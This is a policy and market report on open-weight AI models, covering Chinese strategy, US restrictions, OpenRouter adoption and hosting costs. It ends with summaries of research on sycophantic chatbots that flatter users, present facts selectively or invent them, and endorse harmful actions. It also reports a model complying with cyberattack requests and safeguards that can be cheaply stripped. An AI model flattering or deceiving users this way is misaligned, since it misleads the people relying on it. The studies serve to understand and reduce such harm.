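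Publishing weights also brings influence abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. The Atlantic Council notes that 29 countries had set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, the day before. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's expansion in telecoms. In Sharma's account, China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and gains customers who depend on it.

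### How developers limit what they give away

The House committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them bear those losses. Several have looked for ways to make money from models whose weights they publish. Moonshot kept each of its last two models to itself for ten to twelve days before publishing the weights, only about a tenth of the time between the two releases. Kimi K3's licence probably matters more, because it lets Moonshot charge large hosts that would otherwise undercut it.

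On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek began charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for the text its models produce. Mozilla records this as the first rise in list price by an open-weight developer. DeepSeek's permissive licence limits how much it can raise prices, since other hosts can serve the same weights for less.

Developers can protect revenue by publishing their lesser models and keeping their best one closed. Alibaba published many Qwen models, but the Atlantic Council reported in July that the company had kept its flagship Max models closed.

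Misuse gives developers a weaker commercial reason to withhold weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to rob a bank, the loss falls on the bank, which may never have been the developer's customer. Developers may still care about such harm, but they have little commercial reason to, which is part of the case for government rules.

### American developers return to open weights

OpenAI lost few sales by publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. State of AI puts their reasoning close to that of o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI already sold. In the same week, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 without publishing its weights. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

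Meta has changed course twice. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness didn't hurt Meta because its business wasn't selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published. Chinese developers supplied nearly all the notable open weights that followed. In September 2026, Mozilla wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the previous six weeks.

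Mozilla's introduction doesn't name the lab that returned to open weights, but it is most likely Meta. By late September, Meta had published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for agents. OpenAI had returned a year earlier, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI were new companies and so could not have returned, and Amazon didn't publish Ergo until December. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) uses Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough for a personal device, so Meta may well be keeping its strongest models closed.

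Reflection AI has built its whole business on open models. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, calling itself America's open frontier lab, and released its first model, Beam, a year later. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company and, according to CTB, was discussing options ranging from taking a larger stake to hiring its core team. Reflection has no other large source of income, so it needs backers like Nvidia to keep publishing weights. Nvidia should remain interested in open models as long as they help it sell chips.

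### Beijing keeps its options open

Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options included barring public release. CNAS sees a growing conflict between the influence China gains from open models and the loss of control over how people use them.

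The draft export controls that followed on 16 October were milder. They cover 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but exempt anything already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes outright bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve national defence.

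DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the proposals single out the top-ranked models, which determine how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If the final rules follow the draft, a Chinese developer could freely sell foreigners access to its best model but might need permission to give them the weights. Selling access is also more profitable for most developers, so official and commercial pressure would both favour withholding the weights of the strongest models.

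CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights may be shifting. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Events so far fit the second view better, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments on the draft. But a release made before the rules are final is weak evidence of how officials will apply them.

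### Misuse, defence and dependence

The strongest evidence for restriction concerns hacking. According to CNAS (2026), CAISI asked a DeepSeek model to assist with cyberattacks and internet fraud, such as taking over webcams or tricking people with fake romances, and the model never refused. Comparable American models turned down nearly all of these requests. Better refusals would not have helped for long, since the House committee estimates that users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee also cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October. Public reports say the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model.

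Technology companies reached a different conclusion about such risks in a joint letter of 24 July, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses. This argument is strongest for a bank or hospital that can't send its code to an outside company. Most other defenders could rent a closed model, which would usually be better.

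The letter also argues that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, while closed models may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. That is true of many faults, but Sequoia points out that weights don't reveal what the developer filtered out of the training data or whether somebody poisoned it.

A separate worry is dependence on China. The House committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly right. A company can switch models without replacing physical equipment, though the committee says this can take months. No supplier can switch off a downloaded copy. But a model is harder to track than a radio, because people can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

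Supporters of openness worry more about dependence on a few American labs. They warn in their letter that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. Customers who hold the weights can keep their data and the improvements they make, and can change hosts if the price rises.

Cheap competition may also discourage investment in frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. A lab that spent $2 billion developing a model would have to earn $500 million a month to break even if a free equivalent took all its customers after four months, but $250 million a month if that happened after eight.

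Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. The example does exaggerate the danger, because customers don't all leave on the day a free model catches up. The largest data centres have also kept growing rapidly while open-weight models were mostly a few months behind, so these models haven't stopped investment, though they may have slowed it.

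Anthropic, a closed lab, fears that authoritarian governments will use powerful models for military advantage and repression, but it doesn't think this danger depends on whether the weights are open. A model trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army might be the most dangerous. This is an argument for slowing Chinese developers down, and a rule against publishing weights would not affect such a model.

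Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers decide how openly to release each model according to its assessed risk. This requires accurate assessments, but as CNAS warns, nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and an open model that wrongly passes will spread around the world. If the model is closed, its developer can still withdraw it. It is therefore reasonable to demand a larger margin of safety for open weights, even though this would hold back some harmless models.

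### What Washington has considered

Kimi K3's release in July turned this argument into a political dispute. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the Trump administration was almost certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and 178 other founders and companies wrote to oppose restrictions. The Atlantic Council reports that nearly half of the founders who replied to a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products.

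The joint letter followed two days later. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the French developer Mistral, and CEPA reports that OpenAI added its name within days. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that become more valuable when good models are free. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions, but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern.

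Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. By mid-October, the government had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress focused on what the government buys. One bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

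| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using or buying covered Chinese models, or software built on them | Introduced 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Proposed, not law in mid-October |
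| Disclosure rule | Make American companies say publicly that they use Chinese models | Under consideration on 18 November |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and fund American alternatives | Published 20 November |

The last of these came from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China. Their report makes twelve recommendations, including systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want American open-weight developers to have access to federal computing resources, and they want agencies to use those developers' products.

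The administration appears to prefer a gentler approach. Officials see disclosure as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters article in the Jerusalem Post. The chairmen published their report hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi in Shenzhen.

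Just Security would instead base restrictions on testing every model against the same standards, whether open or closed, American or foreign. It expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Such a rule would be fairer than a list of companies, and Chinese developers would know what to fix. American open models might fail too if users can easily strip out their safeguards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

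### What a ban could and could not do

A ban can't remove copies that people already have. Adding a company to the Entity List would also do little, because the list restricts what Americans send to the company, not what they download from it. Zhipu is already on the list and still publishes some of the strongest open weights.

A ban would mainly deter organisations with something to lose by breaking it. American cloud companies would stop hosting the models, Hugging Face would have to take them down, and cautious firms would drop them on their lawyers' advice. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Large hosts are an obvious chokepoint for a domestic ban, because few users can afford the hardware to run a model with trillions of weights. Legitimate use in the United States would therefore fall sharply, but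 the ban would barely affect criminals who rent servers abroad.

Enforcers would also have to recognise altered models. Section 1651 covers any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one, whether by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Sequoia says that Western developers use Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek as teacher models and as sources of training data. Read literally, the section could cover some American models whose developers might not know how much of their data came from a Chinese model.

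Raschka's figures give a rough idea of the effect of a complete ban. On 3 December, Americans who wanted weights from an American developer would have had to settle for Ergo, which was nearly three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap would have been larger before Ergo's release on 1 December. Companies in other countries would have kept access to both models, which was Y Combinator's main objection.

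American open-weight developers would gain customers, however, and CNAS argues that Chinese models are currently displacing these developers. Whether that would lead to better American models depends on how the developers spent the income. Subsidised computing, which the House chairmen also recommend, would help them without taking anything away from users. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes helping them with a legal safe harbour for open weights.

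### When a government restricts a closed model

The US government has acted more forcefully against American closed models than against Chinese open ones. In June it issued a directive on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to turn both off worldwide. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

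Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as a model that any company in any country could download and run. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and the Japanese lab Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats all three as responses to the American directive. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so only the model's release date and marketing could have been a response.

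Restrictions like this lower the standard that trailing developers have to meet. A Brazilian bank that lost Fable 5 in June needed the best model it could be sure of keeping, even if that model was worse than Fable 5. Other American models were still on sale, so GLM-5.2's advantage was mostly that the bank could count on keeping it. If the US government cut foreigners off from all the top American models, an open-weight developer could offer the best model available in Brazil while still six months behind the frontier.

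Withholding a closed model can also give defenders time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, after the model had found hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser. By September, according to the House committee, an American frontier lab had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. That may overstate the change, since the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index in October.

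The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether limiting access controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. In this case, limiting access seems to have delayed wider access by about five months. The delay is useful mainly if software makers use it to repair the flaws such models can find.

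## Which models people and companies use

Publishing weights gives people more models to choose from but doesn't determine which ones they use. Software developers have adopted open-weight models on a large scale, but most chatbot users outside China have not. The two most popular chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, each have about a billion users and run on closed models.

### Developer traffic on OpenRouter

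An app that uses OpenRouter names a model in each request, so its developer can switch to a competitor's model by changing one line of text. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026, ranked by tokens, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Traffic is still concentrated. According to OpenRouter, DeepSeek received 31.8% of text requests in the week beginning 2 November, OpenAI 19.3% and Anthropic 5.8%. The top three developers together received nearly two-thirds. Lambert calls adoption of open models "brutally concentrated", because so many are available that developers never try most of them.

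The most capable open-weight models are not the most popular. During one week in November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 55.4 trillion tokens, almost 13 times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three of the four most-used models that week were fast, cheap "Flash" versions. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers are moving easier tasks from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. So the traffic mostly shows that cheap models are now good enough for routine work. It would probably look similar if the best open-weight model were several months further behind the frontier.

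Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model or how much they spend, as OpenRouter warns. An agent that rereads a large program at every step can use millions of tokens for one programmer, while someone asking for a recipe uses a few hundred. A model that costs a tenth as much per token as its rival must process ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

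Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, put OpenRouter's total traffic at 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026. Google's own service for developers handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute that month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 320 trillion a week, about twice the total for all models on OpenRouter.

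OpenRouter is smaller still when measured by spending. It charges a fee of about 5%, and Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $140 million in July, which implies that customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year on models. Even if its revenue kept growing by 29% a month, customers would have spent less than $1 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's was $10 billion.

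The customers are also unusual. Zhang and colleagues describe them as application developers who want to be able to switch, which makes them more sensitive to price and capability than other buyers. The group excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a model developer's own chatbot.

OpenRouter also misses some use of open-weight models. If a hospital runs Qwen on its own server, nobody outside the hospital can count the requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports 1.7 billion downloads from Hugging Face, but downloads don't measure use either, since a company may download a model and never use it, or serve a million customers from a single copy. OpenRouter's 31.8% for DeepSeek is therefore a share of one marketplace, and nobody has the data to turn it into a share of all AI use.

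### Consumer audiences

OpenAI told reporters in December that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Companies count users in different ways, so The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares their figures with estimates from Sensor Tower, a research company that applies one method to every app.

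| Service | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion a week (December 2026) | 1.1 billion a month |
| Gemini | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 662 million a month |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | |
| Claude | None published | 245 million a month |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | |

Google claimed 900 million users for Gemini in May, over a third more than Sensor Tower's estimate. OpenAI's figure may be too high too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. These errors are too small to change the conclusion that a few companies serve most chatbot users. However, the comparison leaves out Chinese services, including DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on its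 open-weight models.

Consumer use is spreading slightly across AI companies, mainly the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November 2025, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. Claude's mobile app had about 17 times as many users in August 2026 as a year earlier, when it had only nine million.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily spread its users across companies. The Meta AI assistant reached a billion monthly users in 2025 running on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download. Most of those people used it because Meta had built it into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and Meta decided how it answered them by default.

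AI labs rank differently by revenue than by audience size. By Sensor Tower's estimate, Claude had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users, yet Anthropic took in 70% more than OpenAI in the third quarter. Some of the revenue gap may come from accounting, since Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. But most of it must come from customers who pay far more than an ordinary chatbot user, such as companies that run coding agents all day. A lab can therefore earn the most without being the most influential over what the public reads.

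### Why open models reach production less often

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished product that people rely on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

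That 12-point difference reverses the lead. Multiplying the figures shows that about 40% of all the developers have an open model in production and 45% have a closed one. The survey also counts each developer once, regardless of how many users their product has.

Developers who used open models most often named infrastructure costs as a challenge (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models performed too poorly. SlashData concludes that the problem is mostly the work of running a model, which a closed model's developer does for its customers.

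Differences by company size offer some support for this. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, but for open models it rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises would do much better with open models than small businesses do. Closed models may also have an advantage at large companies because, as Mozilla notes, they usually come with the security certifications and privacy terms that those companies require. A large company may therefore find it quicker to approve a closed model even if its engineers could run an open one well.

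The low figure for poor performance may also understate the problem. Developers who found an open model too weak may have stopped using it before the survey. Others may use an open model for experiments and a closed one for the finished product because the closed one is better, without considering the open model's performance a "challenge". But Mozilla found that people who had stopped using open models were more likely to name operational problems than those who still used them. This supports SlashData's explanation, though it relies on people's own accounts of why they stopped.

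### What it costs to run a large open model

Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight graphics chips each, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. At $2 an hour per chip, renting all 64 would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year, excluding engineers' pay.

Much of this hardware just holds the model. If each of K3's roughly three trillion weights takes up one byte, the weights fill about three terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding them would take about 38 H100s. The other chips provide space for users' conversations and make replies faster.

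A host can use these chips much more efficiently than most of its customers could. The chips read the active weights from memory to produce each token, but one read can serve many people's requests. A host with thousands of customers spreads the cost across all of them, while a company with its own cluster pays for every hour, including nights when nobody is using it. If a host charged $5 per million tokens, a company renting 64 chips would need to process about 26 million tokens an hour, day and night, before its own cluster became cheaper.

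Smaller models are much easier to run, and a company with confidential data may accept a weaker one that fits on a single server. But most people have to use the strongest open-weight models through a host, which gives the host some of the control that a closed model's developer has. The host can withdraw a model, add standing instructions, keep records of requests, or save money by compressing the weights in a way that makes the answers slightly worse, which a customer may not notice.

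The host's control is weaker in one respect, because customers can switch hosts and keep the same weights. This protects them only when several hosts offer the model. Fewer companies can afford to host Kimi K3 than a small model, and the largest hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Routing services can reduce dependence on any single host, but they can also become powerful themselves, because their rankings and default settings can influence which models developers try. On 19 August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy the routing service OpenRouter. Sacra reported a price of roughly $10 billion during the talks, about 71 times OpenRouter's annual revenue. OpenRouter has plenty of competition for now, because companies such as Vercel and Databricks have added routing to their own products.

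### How open models affect prices and market shares

Open models are usually much cheaper than closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found their prices were 70 to 90% lower than those of equally capable closed models. One of the studies, by Demirer and colleagues, also found that open models' share of one marketplace changes with their relative price and capability.

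Established developers rarely respond to cheaper competitors by cutting the prices of models they already sell. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 at about a tenth of its competitors' prices, Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices on OpenRouter barely moved over eight weeks. They estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money. Customers usually have to switch models to benefit from the competition, because the price of their old one rarely falls.

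Zhang and colleagues used weekly data from 2024 to 2026 to measure how this switching affects a model's revenue. The median frontier model lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers swap one of a company's models for another.

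The first-year breakdown is based on only 28 models and relies on the assumption that older models' appeal stays constant. Rivals' share of the loss ranges from 53% to 90% depending on how old a model must be to count as "older", but it is more than half under each of the main versions of this assumption.

A model can lose market share this quickly and still keep most of its revenue. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than it had near launch. In a market growing more slowly, the same loss of share would have reduced its revenue much more.

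Open-weight progress matters even if the frontier labs stop competing with one another. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a closed model then loses share at a rate of:

θ × s₀ × g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, s₀ is the market share of the open-weight alternative, and g is the rate at which that alternative improves. The estimate of θ is 2.74. If open weights had a fifth of the market and improved by one standard deviation of capability a year, close to the pace of paid models on OpenRouter, a closed model's share would shrink at a continuous rate of about 0.55 a year, which is a 42% fall over the year. If every competitor improved at that pace, a model with 5% of the market would lose about 93% of its share in a year.

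The 42% only illustrates the formula, since Zhang and colleagues don't separately measure how much revenue the leaders lose to open weights. They count DeepSeek's paid models as rivals, just as they count Google's. The formula also assumes that open-weight models would keep improving at the old rate after the frontier labs stopped. That seems unlikely while open-weight developers learn so much from closed models, so 42% is probably too high.

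Their results also suggest that OpenRouter's customers don't care much about openness itself. After accounting for capability, price and other features, open weights had no clear effect on a model's share. This makes sense in a marketplace where someone else runs the model, since customers who want open weights to keep data on their own machines would mostly not use it.

### How investors react

Björkegren looked for signs of investors' expectations in bond yields around 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the 30 trading days around a typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one.

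One theory links higher long-term interest rates to expectations of either great abundance or catastrophe, since both make saving for the future less worthwhile. Under this theory, investors think open releases make extreme outcomes more likely. Björkegren also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that open models lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems.

Neither explanation is well established. The result is valid only if release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds, and in some tests the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Share prices would be better evidence of whether investors expect open models to reduce the leaders' profits. Björkegren found hints of lower returns for AI-related American technology companies around open releases, but the data were too noisy to support a conclusion.

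### Why chatbot users switch less than developers

Developers can test two models on the same task and send their traffic to the better or cheaper one, but consumers rarely compare chatbots. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* found that for most of that year, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another major provider's chatbot. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor.

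Even among OpenRouter's customers, loyalty varies with the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model lost half its share of programming traffic in nine weeks and half its share of health traffic in 38 weeks. Its share of translation traffic didn't fall during the first year. Programmers quickly notice when a better model fixes a bug the old one couldn't, but someone asking about a sore knee may find both models' answers equally convincing. If consumers also find chatbots' answers equally convincing, small improvements in capability will do little to make them switch.

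Users also have little financial reason to switch, because the most popular chatbots have free versions. Open-weight developers can undercut closed models that charge by the token, but not free apps. Lambert expects people outside the wealthiest countries to use mostly free applications like ChatGPT or open-weight models, with businesses more likely to need open-weight models.

Chatbot users often change models, usually without changing companies. Labs typically make a new model the default in their own chatbots, so Zhang and colleagues expect old models to lose traffic there at least as fast as on OpenRouter. Unlike developers on OpenRouter, who have to choose the replacement themselves, ChatGPT users get whichever one OpenAI picks.

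## Experiments on agreeable chatbots

OpenAI chooses which model ChatGPT's users get, and the model comes with a default level of sycophancy. Researchers have studied how sycophancy affects users through mathematical models and experiments on thousands of people, and their results seem to conflict. In several studies, agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves. In another, which covered 30 decisions, an ordinary sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial inclinations.

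### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots, such as having made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. It models a user who always updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and a chatbot that flatters her in some of its replies.

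In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the surer she is of it, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one, and she updates her belief.

Take the woman who wants to open a café, and suppose that her plan is in fact a bad one. She starts out 50% sure that it will work. With the probabilities Chandra and colleagues chose, 40% of the facts about a bad plan are encouraging, compared with 60% for a good plan. She says she thinks the café will work. An impartial chatbot would mention one of its two facts at random, but a flattering one mentions an encouraging fact, or invents one if it has none. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she calculates:

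chance that the café works = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

She is now 60% sure, which makes her more likely to express optimism in the next round and hear more good news. A second encouraging fact makes her 69% sure. Once she has heard twelve more encouraging facts than discouraging ones, she is over 99% sure, the level at which Chandra and colleagues count her as having spiralled.

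A chatbot can flatter a user with only true facts. If 40% of all the facts are encouraging and the chatbot has two to choose from, at least one will be encouraging 64% of the time. When the user voices doubt, the chatbot looks for a discouraging fact instead. If it always flatters her this way, she hears more good news than bad once she is about 71% sure.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, almost no users became 99% sure of something false. With a chatbot that flattered in every reply and could invent facts, half of them did. Flattery in just one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but not to the level of an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled users, but less often than one that invented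 facts to please them.

They then modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often from its replies. Far fewer of these users spiralled. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were flattering, more of them still spiralled than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and users learned to ignore it. A flattering chatbot limited to true facts caused more spiralling among these users than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

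But the risk that remains after a warning is small. The warned user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters. By the rules of probability, her chance of becoming 99% sure of something false is at most about 1%, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from users who think the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny rate matters, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

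The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or bank manager to consult, and no other way to check what the chatbot tells her. The simulation shows that flattery can mislead a careful reasoner, but not how many real people it misleads.

### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make a similar argument about a chatbot that supplies examples. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the world. A sycophantic one draws them from whatever theory the user has just put forward, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. If users put forward theories in proportion to their confidence in them, the average belief doesn't move at all:

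average of p(theory | old data, new example) = p(theory | old data)

Individual people's beliefs do change, though. Suppose 100 people each give a true theory a 30% chance and a false one 70%. After a long conversation with this chatbot, about 30 of them will be nearly certain of the true theory and about 70 nearly certain of the false one. With unbiased examples, all 100 would move toward certainty in the true theory.

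To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a well-known guessing game. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something like "numbers that increase by two". Participants saw three sequences in total, and after each one they guessed the rule and rated their confidence. The chatbot had different instructions for each group.

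| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% | |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no advice on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

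People with the default chatbot were the least likely to find the rule, yet they became slightly more confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find it, but they could tell that their guesses were wrong.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that sequences fitting the participant's guess would lead to fewer discoveries than sequences contradicting it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The large gap between the default chatbot and random sequences came from an exploratory comparison. About 16% of the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess. Even if everyone who left would have failed, the random group's success rate would be about 25%, still four times the default's.

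Whether the default chatbot was sycophantic is also debatable. Someone running a guessing game might think the job is to show players whether their guess works, which Batista and Griffiths list as one possible explanation. The chatbot told to flatter led to twice as many discoveries as the default one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the praise. No group played without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone.

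### Advice about personal conflicts

Sycophancy may do more harm in conflicts between people, where the chatbot has only the user's account. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models (four closed, seven open-weight) endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action much more often than humans, who did so 39% of the time.

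Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. They seem to mean 49 percentage points, because that is the average of the gaps they report for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). The Reddit result also treats the forum's verdict as correct, though the finding held when they used paid crowdworkers' judgements instead.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

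| Agreeable compared with critical replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (7-point scale) | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the difference.

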